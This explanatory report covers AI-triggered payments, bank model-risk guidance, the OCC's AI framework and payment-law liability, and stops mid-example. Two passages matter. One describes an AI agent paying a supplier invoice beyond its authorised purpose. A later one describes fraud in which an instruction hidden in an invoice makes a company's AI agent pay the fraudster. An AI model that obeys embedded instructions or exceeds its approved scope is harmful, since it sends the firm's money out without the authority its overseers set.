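# Accountability and approval authority for AI-triggered financial transfers without human review

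## What is an AI-triggered transfer, and where does money now move without human review?

An *AI-triggered transfer* is a movement of money that starts because an AI system decided to make it or produced the output that set it off. The money may go to a supplier, another of the firm's own accounts, or a subsidiary abroad. Companies have automated payments for decades, mostly without AI. A payroll run or a standing order, for example, follows instructions that someone wrote beforehand. Now some firms feed the output of a forecasting model straight into their payment systems. Card networks and banks have also begun to carry payments started by *AI agents*, which are systems that plan and take actions through tools, such as a payment interface, with limited human direction.

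In all these cases, the *trigger logic* is the set of rules, models, prompts and settings that determine when money moves, how much, from where and to whom. The phrase "capital shifts", sometimes used in this context, here means movements of funds between accounts, entities or uses. It does not refer to regulatory capital, the shareholders' money and similar funds that a bank must hold to absorb losses. A bank that moves $50 million between two of its own accounts has shifted capital in the first sense, but its regulatory capital is unchanged.

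### One payment, step by step

A company may want to keep a fixed sum in the account from which it pays suppliers, an arrangement treasurers call a target balance. *Application of Programmability to Commercial Banking and Payments* (Toh, Brownworth and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper from J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit Kinexys and the MIT Digital Currency Initiative, describes the messages exchanged with the bank when the company's own software maintains that balance. When a supplier payment leaves the account, the bank sends a debit notification. The software requests the current balance, the bank returns a report, and the software calculates the shortfall. The result is the *decision* to transfer a specific amount from one account to another. The software then drafts an *instruction*, a payment message in a standard format that names the accounts and the amount.

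In a manual process, the next step is *approval*, when a second employee reviews and agrees to the instruction. During *release*, the firm sends the approved instruction to its bank, which runs its own checks, such as fraud and sanctions screening, before letting the payment go. The last step is *settlement*, when the bank debits one account and credits the other.

Any of these steps can happen without a person, and in ordinary payments most already do. Software reads the balance, drafts the message, screens the names and posts the entries. Approval is the step that matters, because an employee who reviews and agrees to each instruction has judged that particular payment, even if software did everything else. A firm removes that employee by approving a class of transfers in advance, such as any top-up of one account from another up to a stated sum. Each top-up then relies on an approval that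 someone gave weeks or months earlier, without knowing its amount or date.

The decision can also move out of the company and onto its bank's systems. Toh and colleagues describe *bank-side programmability*, in which the client places its logic on those systems. Because they already hold the balances and can start payments, the company and bank no longer need to exchange notifications and reports. A programmed step can also run in the middle of another payment. If an account lacks the funds to pay a supplier, the platform pauses the payment, draws the shortfall from a second account and then resumes. This is faster and less prone to failure, but it makes responsibility harder to trace. When company and bank exchange messages, each keeps a record of who requested what, and Toh and colleagues acknowledge that conventional systems separate responsibility more clearly. They propose an audit function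 that shows where the client's code ended and the bank's processing began.

The importance of a missing approval depends partly on when a payment reaches *finality*, the point after which nobody can undo it without the recipient's consent. Most transfers on Kinexys's deposit platform complete in seconds, so a reviewer who spots a mistake the next morning is too late to stop the payment. The treasurer can return money sent to another of the company's own accounts, but the firm has to ask an outside payee to send it back. Citi's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) still lists finality among the advantages of instant payments for purchases by AI agents, and it is an advantage for the seller.

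### Authority and review

Firms had rules about who may commit their money long before software could do it. *Delegated authority* is the written power, passed down from the board, to commit the firm's money up to stated limits. A board might allow the treasurer to commit $20 million and a treasury manager $2 million. If software starts a transfer that no person approves, the firm has to decide whose authority the software is using and for what amounts.

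*Segregation of duties* means splitting a task so that no one person or system can both start and approve it. In payments, this usually takes the form of *maker-checker*, where one party enters the payment and another approves it. This is meant to stop a single mistake or dishonest employee from sending money out. An AI agent that picks the payee and also marks the payment as approved performs both roles.

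Two further terms describe how closely a person watches. A *human-in-the-loop* reviews and approves each action before the system carries it out. A *human-on-the-loop* monitors the system and can step in, but does not approve each action. An essay that J.P. Morgan published in 2026 illustrates the first arrangement with an invented manufacturer in London. Overnight, an AI workflow detects that a supplier has changed its invoicing currency, which would leave the firm with a $2.3 million currency mismatch over the quarter. The workflow proposes a 90-day hedge, prices it against three quotes and queues the trade. In the morning the treasurer reads a two-sentence summary and approves the trade nine seconds later. The treasurer can decide this quickly because the hedge is within limits that the firm authorised beforehand. If the firm had let the hedge go through immediately and only shown it on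 a dashboard, the treasurer would have been on the loop. The two arrangements can therefore differ less in practice than their definitions suggest.

Banks also have *model risk management* (MRM), a set of practices for listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models they rely on. A forecast that triggers a payment seems to belong under MRM, but supervisors' guidance on MRM excludes some kinds of trigger logic.

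### Three kinds of trigger logic

The simplest kind of transfer follows a fixed rule. In an example from Toh and colleagues, the system checks account A at 6 p.m. and moves any excess over $1,000,000 to account B. If the account holds $1,350,000, the system moves $350,000. Treasurers call this a *sweep*. Anyone in the department can read the rule and work out by hand what it will do on a given evening.

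A sweep that follows a fixed rule can still cause harm. If a customer pays in $40 million by mistake at 5:55 p.m., the sweep moves that money with the rest of the balance, because the rule doesn't check where a balance came from. But a reader of the rule could have foreseen such failures. A fixed rule is not AI, and the transfers it starts are AI-triggered only if an AI system supplies one of the inputs.

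A predictive model supplies such an input. Instead of a fixed $1,000,000, the system leaves whatever the model expects the account to need. Suppose an account holds $8 million, the model forecasts $5 million of payments tomorrow, and the treasurer wants a $1 million margin. The system moves out the remaining $2 million. If the payments come to $8 million, the account is $2 million short, and either the payments fail or the company borrows. The arithmetic is as simple as in the sweep, but the result depends on the judgement in the forecast, and a person who approved the arithmetic has not approved any particular number.

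Ant International, a payments company that grew out of the Alibaba group, runs a system of this kind. According to Toh and colleagues, its treasury software forecasts how much cash each of its centres will need and starts payment instructions on Kinexys based on those forecasts. Cash above the forecast goes to a central account where it can earn more, and paying accounts receive cash before they are expected to need it. Toh and colleagues mention no human approval between forecast and payment, though they do not rule it out.

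In their paper, they also argue against using a forecast at all, because cash forecasting is "probabilistic, uncertain, and often inaccurate". Kinexys has worked with the engineering group Siemens to explore replacing it with two fixed rules. One empties the account at the end of the day, and the other draws money back when a payment would otherwise fail. A treasurer who can fund a payment in seconds at any hour has less need to predict it. Where that works, the firm can automate transfers with rules that a person can read.

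An AI agent goes further than either, because it chooses the transfer itself. Citi's Anton Abraham, in *Agenticism, Beyond the Transaction*, describes an inversion in which systems that used to execute people's decisions increasingly make the decisions, within boundaries people set. Suppose a treasurer gives an agent access to bank balances, the invoice ledger, currency quotes and a payment interface, and instructs it to keep every subsidiary funded at the lowest cost. When the London subsidiary runs short, the agent might move dollars from Singapore, convert euros held in Frankfurt, or draw on a credit line. It might also hold back a supplier's payment. The firm approved a goal, a set of tools and, if it was careful, some limits, but nobody specified any of these transfers in advance.

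Two technical differences make AI agents harder to oversee than the predictive models banks have long used for tasks such as fraud screening. Those predictive models generally return the same output for the same inputs and don't change until developers update them, according to *The Next Wave Arrives*, a study by Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025) for the US nonprofit FinRegLab. The language models inside many agents sample from a range of possible outputs, so the same request can produce different results. When several agents work together, checking each component separately may not show how they will behave in combination.

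The three kinds can also be combined. J.P. Morgan's essay proposes a "policy-compiled treasury," in which a firm writes its approval thresholds and payment holds as machine-readable code and agents can act only within those limits. The agent chooses the transfer, but fixed rules determine whether it can go through.

### What is live in 2026

Banks and payment firms publish volumes for several kinds of automated money movement, though they do not all count the same thing. Shahmir Khaliq, head of Citi's services business, gave the bank's figures at Citi's *2026 Investor Day* (2026). J.P. Morgan published figures for Kinexys the same year. The card network Visa has counted payments over x402, an open protocol that lets software pay other software, typically for data or computing time.

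| System | What starts a transfer | Published volume |
|---|---|---|
| Citi's liquidity sweeps | Standing rules agreed with the client | Over $24 trillion a year (Citi) |
| Citi Token Services | Client instructions; Citi reports no AI trigger | Close to $1 billion a day (Citi) |
| Kinexys | Client instructions and fixed rules; AI forecasts at Ant International | $7 billion a day on average (J.P. Morgan) |
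| x402 | Software of any kind, AI agents included | About $15.0 million since May 2025, in 109.6 million payments (Visa) |

Citi's sweeps are by far the largest of these flows, and also the oldest and simplest. They average about $66 billion per calendar day and serve more than 2,700 clients in over 80 countries. Toh and colleagues note that conventional products of this type usually run at a set time, with few conditions. No one approves individual sweeps, and no AI is involved. Most large companies are therefore used to money moving without human review. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, likewise said in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money.

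Two newer services, Citi Token Services and Kinexys, record customers' deposits on a blockchain, a shared ledger, so that money can move between accounts at any hour. The deposits are *programmable* when clients can attach rules to them. Citi's service runs in five locations, in dollars and euros, and Khaliq said that multinational clients mainly use it to manage liquidity and working capital. Kinexys has processed more than $4 trillion since it began. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan and DBS Launch 24/7 Tokenized Transfer Solution* (2026), J.P. Morgan and the Singaporean bank DBS joined their networks in November 2026 so that customers can send dollars after hours.

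Neither service in itself amounts to AI moving money. A blockchain deposit account allows fast transfers, which anything from a clerk to an AI agent can trigger. The most prominent examples so far are rule-based. J.P. Morgan says its payments with Siemens follow pre-programmed rules and start whenever the conditions are met, with no person needed to confirm them. PYMNTS reported in December 2025 that BMW had become the first company to carry out a fully preprogrammed currency transaction on Kinexys (*BMW Helps JPMorgan Drive Blockchain-Based FX Payments*). Among the clients J.P. Morgan has written about, Ant International stands out because AI forecasts start its transfers, though the only published volume is "billions of dollars" by 2024.

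These volumes are also small compared with ordinary banking. J.P. Morgan's payments business handles about $12 trillion a day, according to American Banker's *Even JPMorgan Payments feels pressure to compete with fintechs*. All of Kinexys amounts to about 0.06% of that. Citi's tokenised deposits are under 0.02% of the $6 trillion it processes daily.

Payments that agents start are smaller still, though they involve AI more directly. In December 2025 Visa (2025) announced that it and its partners had completed "hundreds" of them. By November 2026 more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets had joined Visa's programme to prepare for such payments, though enrolment does not show how many payments are made. Visa (2026) was also opening the programme to merchants and payment processors. On Mastercard's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, its chief executive, Michael Miebach, said it was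 "early days" and that the numbers were not yet significant overall, though they were rising week on week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. In May 2026 the trading platform Robinhood launched accounts from which a customer's agent can trade. These accounts keep the money separate from the customer's other funds and have spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off.

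By contrast, x402 handles very many payments of about 14 cents each. Visa and the analytics firm Artemis later put the total at $19 million, with roughly 4,000 wallets making about 90% of the spending, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. A simple script can make such a payment as easily as an AI agent can, so not all of that sum reflects an AI system's decision.

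What AI agents do with money inside banks is harder to establish. PYMNTS's *Banks Shift AI From Chatbots to Autonomous Money Movement* reported in February 2026 that agents in financial institutions now "move money based on live signals", but it named no institution that lets them do so. It also mentioned AI that authorises payments in under 200 milliseconds, but that means deciding whether to let a customer's payment through, not starting one.

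The banks' own accounts are more cautious. When Citi launched Arc, its platform for building AI agents, Citi's *Introducing AI Agents* (2026) presented the agents as an aid to human judgement on tasks such as research. The AI uses Khaliq described to investors were in sales support, software development, document handling and client service. At J.P. Morgan, Zack Anderson, the payments business's chief data and analytics officer, told a press event in June 2026 that most AI agents work in the background, making payment flows more efficient and reliable. J.P. Morgan summed up his view of the treasury as "next, but not yet", because data, policies and governance have to come first. The bank's essay uses a hypothetical case, in which an agent moves $340 million at 3 a.m., to raise the question of who is accountable. The nearest thing to a live case is a trial. PYMNTS's *Hyundai Card and JPMorgan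 Test AI Agents' Payments Abilities* (2026) reported in November that the South Korean card company and Kinexys were testing payments by AI agents.

Companies' treasury departments lag behind the banks that sell to them. Abraham observes that most still approve payments in batches, with people overseeing the controls. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026), a research firm that surveys corporate treasurers, found in February that roughly half of the large companies in its study had deployed some form of AI in treasury, often basic process automation. Fewer than one in ten had built it into daily work such as forecasting or fraud detection. Treasurers most value AI for account reconciliation, which means matching bank records against the company's books. In a survey of 142 major companies, Crisil Coalition Greenwich found that more than half either use AI for reconciliation or plan to within a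 year. Reconciliation moves no money, but forecasting can once a firm connects the forecast to a payment system, as Ant International has done. Almost half of large corporate treasuries expect to use AI for forecasting, according to Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Companies Overhauling Treasury Departments with AI and Other Digital Tools*.

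## Do model risk rules cover the logic that moves money?

US supervisors' guidance on bank models covers only part of this logic. Of the three kinds of trigger logic, it clearly covers predictive models but leaves out most fixed rules and all AI agents. In November 2026 one US agency gave its examiners a separate framework aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. Both documents concern only banks, and neither is binding on them. A manufacturer whose software tops up its own accounts does not come under them, although its bank does.

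### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

For fifteen years, American banks worked from one text on model risk. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Reserve numbered it SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. It set no minimum bank size, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes.

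According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), SR 11-7 described the duties of boards and senior managers in detail, called for an annual policy review and listed tasks for internal audit. It also addressed separate reporting lines for the staff who check models, how banks pay them, and their explicit authority to challenge developers.

The three agencies replaced the earlier text on 17 April 2026. The new text is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. In that bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its model risk handbook, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models.

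The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* now defines a model more narrowly, as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The word "complex" is new, and the definition no longer includes mathematical theories. The agencies also excluded simple arithmetic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, and generative and agentic AI. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models.

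The status of the text also changed. The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Under a footnote, the agencies may still act if poor model risk management leads a bank to break the law or engage in an unsafe or unsound practice, a term that the OCC and FDIC defined by regulation later in the year.

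Many of the older ideas remain as principles. The agencies still describe sound governance as naming the individuals responsible for each stage of a model's life, from development through validation to monitoring. They no longer specify what a board must do, and they give internal audit a smaller role, generally limited to judging whether the bank's practices are "rigorous and effective".

### How the three kinds of trigger logic fare

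The fixed 6 p.m. sweep falls outside the guidance because it uses simple arithmetic and a rule that always gives the same result for the same balance. It compares the balance with a fixed number and moves the difference.

It can be unclear whether the exclusion applies, because it covers only software with no statistical, economic or financial theory underpinning its "design or use". Suppose an analyst studied three years of payments and set the floor at the level that would have covered the next day's outflows 99% of the time. The floor would then rest on statistical theory, but the sweep itself would still be hardly complex and would make no estimate, so a bank could reasonably exclude it. Excluding the analyst's study would be harder to justify, since it did produce an estimate and someone should repeat it when payment patterns change.

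A forecast of tomorrow's payments fits the definition much better, because a statistical model trained on years of account history takes in data and returns a dollar amount. An average of the last five days' payments probably isn't complex enough to qualify, though it could trigger the same transfer.

For a forecast that does qualify, the guidance describes checks that begin with developers stating the model's purpose clearly and then testing it. Independent experts with enough standing to force changes examine it critically, which the agencies call "effective challenge". Validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need may start sooner if it informs the relevant people of the model's limits and either restricts its use or monitors it more closely. After launch, staff compare the forecasts with actual payments. A single miss, such as a forecast of $5 million when $8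 million went out, may be chance. Repeated misses beyond the bank's own threshold may mean the model needs to be adjusted or rebuilt.

A forecast deserves more attention once it is connected to a payment system. Under the guidance, a model's importance depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how heavily business decisions rest on its output. For example, a bank might build a forecast for a morning report that the treasurer reads and sometimes ignores, then a year later use the same forecast to trigger overnight funding for thirty subsidiaries. The code has not changed, but its output now determines where the cash goes. The agencies regard this as extending a model beyond its original application, and say sound practice is to analyse the new use and review the existing controls. They also ask banks to consider risk in aggregate, which matters here because one wrong forecast could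 leave all thirty subsidiaries short on the same morning.

Even when the system uses a forecast, MRM covers only the estimate. In the earlier example, the system subtracted a $5 million forecast and a margin from the balance and moved the remaining $2 million. The subtraction is arithmetic and the instruction to pay is ordinary software. A validator could confirm that the forecast is accurate without asking who authorised the system to release money based on it.

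The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the rules entirely, on the grounds that it is "novel and rapidly evolving." A forecast from a generative model is therefore excluded, even if it replaces a statistical forecast in the same treasury system and feeds the same payments.

The guidance may cover only part of a system that combines the three kinds, or none of it. When an agent consults a conventional forecasting model before moving cash, the guidance covers the forecast but not the agent's decision. In J.P. Morgan's proposed "policy-compiled treasury", it covers neither the agent nor the coded rules that limit it, so a bank could run the whole arrangement without listing any part of it in its model inventory.

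In a footnote to the guidance, the agencies say that a bank should rely on its own risk management to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance leaves out. This leaves the decision to the bank and does not specify what the controls should be. The guidance also does not address bank-side programmability, in which a client's code runs on the bank's systems. Its section on outside parties concerns models that a bank buys from vendors.

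### The OCC's framework for AI

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a framework that OCC examiners may use when they look at a bank's AI. "Super Intelligence" is the current administration's name for all AI, and it does not imply abilities beyond those of humans. The framework covers payments as well as lending, fraud detection and other everyday business. The OCC says it is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers other AI models.

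The OCC's framework has little legal weight. The law firm Steptoe notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that it creates no new expectations, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The wording is permissive throughout. Mayer Brown observes in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the framework describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC calls it a living document and expects to revise it.

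The April guidance sorts systems by how they work, while the framework sorts them by the consequences if they go wrong. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The sweep that moves a customer's mistaken $40 million is another example of simple logic with large consequences. The lack of any theory behind a rule is a reason to exclude it under the April definition, but the same rule could rank near the top under the framework once an agent can use it to move money.

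The first of the framework's sixteen components covers purpose and permitted use. Before a system goes live, and after any material change, the bank may record what the system is for, what it must not do, who may start it, which data and tools it may use, and when a person has to step in. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's suggestion that a bank state these boundaries "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". For example, a bank could write "May move up to $5 million a day between these six accounts, in dollars, on business days" instead of "Manages intragroup liquidity".

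Activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". Suppose an agent authorised to fund subsidiaries notices an overdue supplier invoice and pays it correctly. The firm has lost nothing, but nobody had authorised the agent to pay suppliers. Under this approach, a bank that checks only whether payments were correct would miss the failure.

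The next step is risk classification. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors that include the consequences of a decision, whether it is reversible, its effect on customers and finances, and the system's autonomy, data sensitivity and scope of permissions. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) describes the framework's four example tiers.

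| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with little or no chance of reversal; high impact; partly or fully autonomous | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; releasing fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; a person monitors | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that agents send to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries for credit memos; assisted research |
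| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools; general staff questions |

An autonomous payment agent is the clearest Tier 1 case. Other transfers are harder to place. An agent that shifts cash between two of a bank's own accounts acts without approval, but the treasurer can usually send the money back, which suggests Tier 2, at least if somebody is watching. An agent that only drafts a payment for the treasurer to approve looks more like Tier 3, unless the approval has become a formality, because the OCC wants human review to be more than a nominal click. The tiers carry no fixed controls or scoring formula, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), so a bank that places an agent in Tier 1 still has to decide which controls to apply.

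Morrison Foerster reports that the board and senior management may set an appetite for AI risk, name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and receive reports on the important uses. Approval authority may apply at "meaningful lifecycle gates", such as first deployment or a major change. This comes closer than the April guidance to identifying who answers for a payment agent, because the owner of a use answers for what the system does with the bank's money, while the April guidance asks for responsible individuals at each stage of a model's life. But the OCC only suggests these roles, and it does not require a separate AI risk appetite. Greenberg Traurig adds that using a vendor's agent does not generally pass the bank's accountability to the vendor.

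The framework also loosely extends model risk management to AI agents. The OCC says some of its principles may be "instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring them. A bank may adjust how often it checks a system, and how independent the checkers are, based on the consequences of failure, how quickly the system changes and how much it depends on outside models. Steptoe explains that a one-time validation may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary or whose supplier keeps updating it.

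The OCC's comparison shows that a rules-based agent can be a serious risk, but the framework concentrates on generative and agentic systems. An ordinary nightly sweep that follows fixed rules, with no agent involved, falls mostly outside both documents, so the bank's usual payment and operational controls have to catch any errors.

### What examiners can enforce

The consequences for a bank that ignores all this depend largely on a rule that the OCC and FDIC published in the Federal Register (2026). The rule took effect on 2 November 2026, two days before the OCC released its framework. It governs *matters requiring attention* (MRAs), the formal findings in which examiners tell a bank to fix something. It also defines an unsafe or unsound practice, which can lead to heavier measures such as a cease-and-desist order.

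Examiners may now issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, or for conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation that has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or could reasonably be expected to if it continues. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also suffices. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), future harm must be "likely", not "merely possible", for a practice to be unsafe or unsound. Harm means financial losses or damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, and damage to reputation alone does not count.

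A bank with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets might let an AI agent pay suppliers up to $50,000 a day with no tested way to stop it. An examiner may well dislike the missing control, but the agent could lose at most about $1.5 million in a month, which would hardly affect the bank's finances. Unless the agent breaks a law, the examiner can offer a *supervisory observation*, an informal comment that the bank need not act on or show to its board.

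If the agent can send one payment a minute of up to $10 million each, and staff need half an hour to notice a fault, it could send out $300 million before anyone intervenes. Even if no loss has occurred, an examiner could argue that one "could reasonably be expected" and issue an MRA. The rule sets no dollar figure for material harm, but it lowers the threshold as a bank's activities become riskier and more complex, and it has examiners look in finer detail, down to single products or business lines.

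A bank can receive an MRA over a small sum if it violates a law. Federal rules on electronic transfers require banks to investigate errors that consumers report. If a customer's agent makes a disputed $80 payment and the bank fails to carry out a required investigation, it has violated those rules. Crowell & Moring caution that the possibility of a future violation is not enough by itself for an MRA.

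Both grounds other than a legal violation depend on "generally accepted standards of prudent operation", and few such standards exist yet for payment agents. The April guidance disclaims any enforceable standard and leaves agents out, while the OCC's framework disclaims any new expectation. An examiner who objects to an agent will probably have to rely on older, more general principles, such as segregation of duties, which do apply to an agent that both picks the payee and approves the payment.

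The Federal Reserve did not join the rule. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has adopted comparable standards through guidance. So a state-chartered bank under the Federal Reserve faces a similar approach with a different legal basis.

Examiners can also ask questions without making a finding, and a bank that cannot answer them has a practical problem whether or not an MRA follows. In October 2026 Reuters reported that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, and how the bank would shut an agent down. The report, carried by Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter. The agencies declined to comment.

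More formal guidance may come. In April 2026 the agencies promised to publish a request for information on model risk "in the near future" that would consider generative and agentic AI in particular. They do not appear to have issued it by early December. The FDIC has published a separate request, but it concerns bank IT examinations. It mentions agentic AI among the forces changing the threats banks face, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

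### Is the flexible approach a good idea?

Supporters of the new guidance point to the faults of the 2011 version. The law firm Davis Polk reports that bankers and their advisers widely saw it as too prescriptive and still unclear in key areas. The new guidance lets a bank focus its effort on the models that matter. A treasury with one important forecast and two hundred minor ones can validate the important one thoroughly and monitor the rest.

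The other argument is that generative and agentic AI moves too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. A rule about payment agents written in 2024 might now describe systems that nobody uses. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, writes that regulators have signalled this view, but insists that banks must still face the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, contends that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

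The agencies defend the higher bar for criticism with a similar argument. In the preamble to their rule, they cite the 2023 runs and failures of Silicon Valley Bank and other large banks, and conclude that supervisors should concentrate on material financial risk. One commenter who supported the rule complained that a high share of findings concerned non-financial matters and that bank staff were spending more and more time on them. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, says the rule puts more of the responsibility for managing downside risk on banks.

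Critics reply that weak procedures are often the first sign of a loss to come. Opponents of the rule told the agencies that it would keep examiners from finding risks early and that it disregarded operational risk, policies and documentation. The agencies answered that their supervisory experience did not support the claim about procedures, and that examiners could still raise such weaknesses as observations. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked the regulators to withdraw the recent limits on examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports the warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

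The critics have the stronger argument on automated payments. A loan book usually goes bad over months, and an examiner can see the trend in the accounts. A failing payment system may show nothing in the accounts until the day it sends the money, and by then the transfer may be final. The evidence available beforehand is mostly documents and tests, such as whether there was a limit and whether anyone had tried the stop control. The agencies want examiners to put these procedural matters second. The rule does let examiners act early where the sums are large enough, as in the $300 million example, but they have to make the case from the limits and speeds, before any loss has occurred.

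The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* separately objects that the April guidance does not specify who governs the consequences of agents' mistakes. Under SR 11-7, it notes, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. Agents often work in networks, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input and a mistake can spread through a whole process. The OCC's later framework partly addresses this with its accountable executives and use-case owners. But an owner for each use does not settle who is accountable when a forecasting agent in one department passes a bad forecast to a payment agent in another.

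### Other supervisors' approaches

Some supervisors outside the US have drawn the boundary more widely. The table compares the two US documents with the principles in the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 (published in 2023), Guideline E-23 from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (published in 2025), and the Monetary Authority of Singapore's proposed guidelines on AI risk management. The Singapore entry is based on the November 2025 consultation draft, and the final guidelines may differ.

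| Document | Firms | Rules and agents | Who answers | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interagency guidance | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Leaves out most fixed rules, and all generative and agentic AI | Individuals responsible for each stage of a model's life | Issued April 2026; not binding |
| OCC framework | National banks, federal savings associations, federal branches of foreign banks | Mainly generative and agentic AI | Accountable executives and use-case owners, as a suggestion | Issued November 2026; for examiners |
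| UK SS1/23 | Banks and other firms with approval to use their own models for capital | Firms consider applying it to complex, material rules; text predates today's agents | A designated senior manager | Took effect May 2024 |
| Canada E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions | AI and machine learning count as models | The model's owner, among other defined roles | Takes effect May 2027 |
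| Singapore draft | All financial institutions | AI, including generative AI and agents | Board and senior management | Proposed November 2025 |

The UK's treatment of coded rules matters most for payments. Suppose a bank has several hundred coded conditions that decide which of forty accounts funds each outgoing payment. The US guidance excludes them because they aren't based on statistics or financial theory. A UK bank within the scope of SS1/23 should consider applying the relevant parts of its model framework to them, because they are complex and materially affect its business. The 6 p.m. sweep is probably too simple to qualify even in the UK. The UK also makes a senior manager responsible for the whole framework, so a supervisor knows whom to contact even when no one is sure which model caused a problem.

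The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the agencies that supervise state-chartered American banks, released its own framework for supervising AI in September 2026, Crowell & Moring reports. The OCC's framework is not written for state-chartered banks, but the firm notes that they face similar legal and operational exposure when their systems move money.

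## Who answers for a transfer that no person approved?

Payment law and contracts determine who pays when a transfer goes wrong, for manufacturers as well as banks. The US model risk guidance and the OCC's framework do not settle that question. Whether the firm broke a duty and whether an individual can be held to account are separate questions, and the answers often differ. A manufacturer can lose $2 million to its own software without breaking any rule. A bank that refunds a customer in full may still have violated the rules for handling the complaint.

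### When a payment order binds the company

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs wire transfers and commercial payment orders. All fifty states have adopted it in substantially identical form, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin. Under Virginia's version, which is typical, a payment order binds a company that authorised it or is responsible for it under the law of agency, the rules on when one person's acts legally bind another (Code of Virginia, *Issue and Acceptance of Payment Order*).

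The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and a court would look for a person with authority. If the board let the treasurer commit $5 million, and the treasurer connected an AI agent to the payment system with a $2.5 million limit, the agent's order for $2 million is very likely the company's own. If a junior analyst connected it without permission, the bank would have to argue that the company had led the bank to believe the analyst had authority.

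The bank rarely needs that argument, because an order can bind a company that never authorised it if the company and the bank have agreed on a *security procedure*, such as a digital signature or a call-back, to verify that orders come from the company. The procedure must be commercially reasonable. The bank must also prove that it accepted the order in good faith and followed both the procedure and any recorded instruction from the company limiting which orders to accept. New York's text, in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, sets the same conditions.

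Judges decide whether a procedure is commercially reasonable. They consider the size, type and frequency of the company's usual payment orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A security check that suits forty payments a month to known suppliers may not suit an agent that sends four thousand. But if a treasurer refuses a reasonable procedure because call-backs would slow the agent down, and agrees in a record to be bound by a weaker one, the company gives up the right to object that the procedure was too weak.

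This kind of security procedure checks only where an order came from, so an AI agent that holds the company's signing key will pass every time, even when the payment makes no sense.

If the company did not authorise the order, it can also defend itself by proving that the person who caused the order was not someone it had entrusted with payments, had no access to its payment systems, and did not get the security information from a source it controlled. Whether the company was careless does not matter. This test is hard to apply to a newer kind of fraud, in which a fraudster hides an instruction in the text of an invoice and the company's AI agent reads it and pays the fraudster. The fraudster stole no key but manipulated the software that held one. A court could well count that as access to the company's systems, and the company would have to prove otherwise.

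### A mistaken $2 million order

Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent pays supplier invoices. The treasurer has capped each payment at $2.5 million, and the bank checks that every order carries the company's digital signature. A supplier sends an invoice for $200,000, but the agent misreads it and orders a payment of $2 million. The supplier is genuine, the account number is correct and the amount is under the cap. The bank sends the money within seconds.

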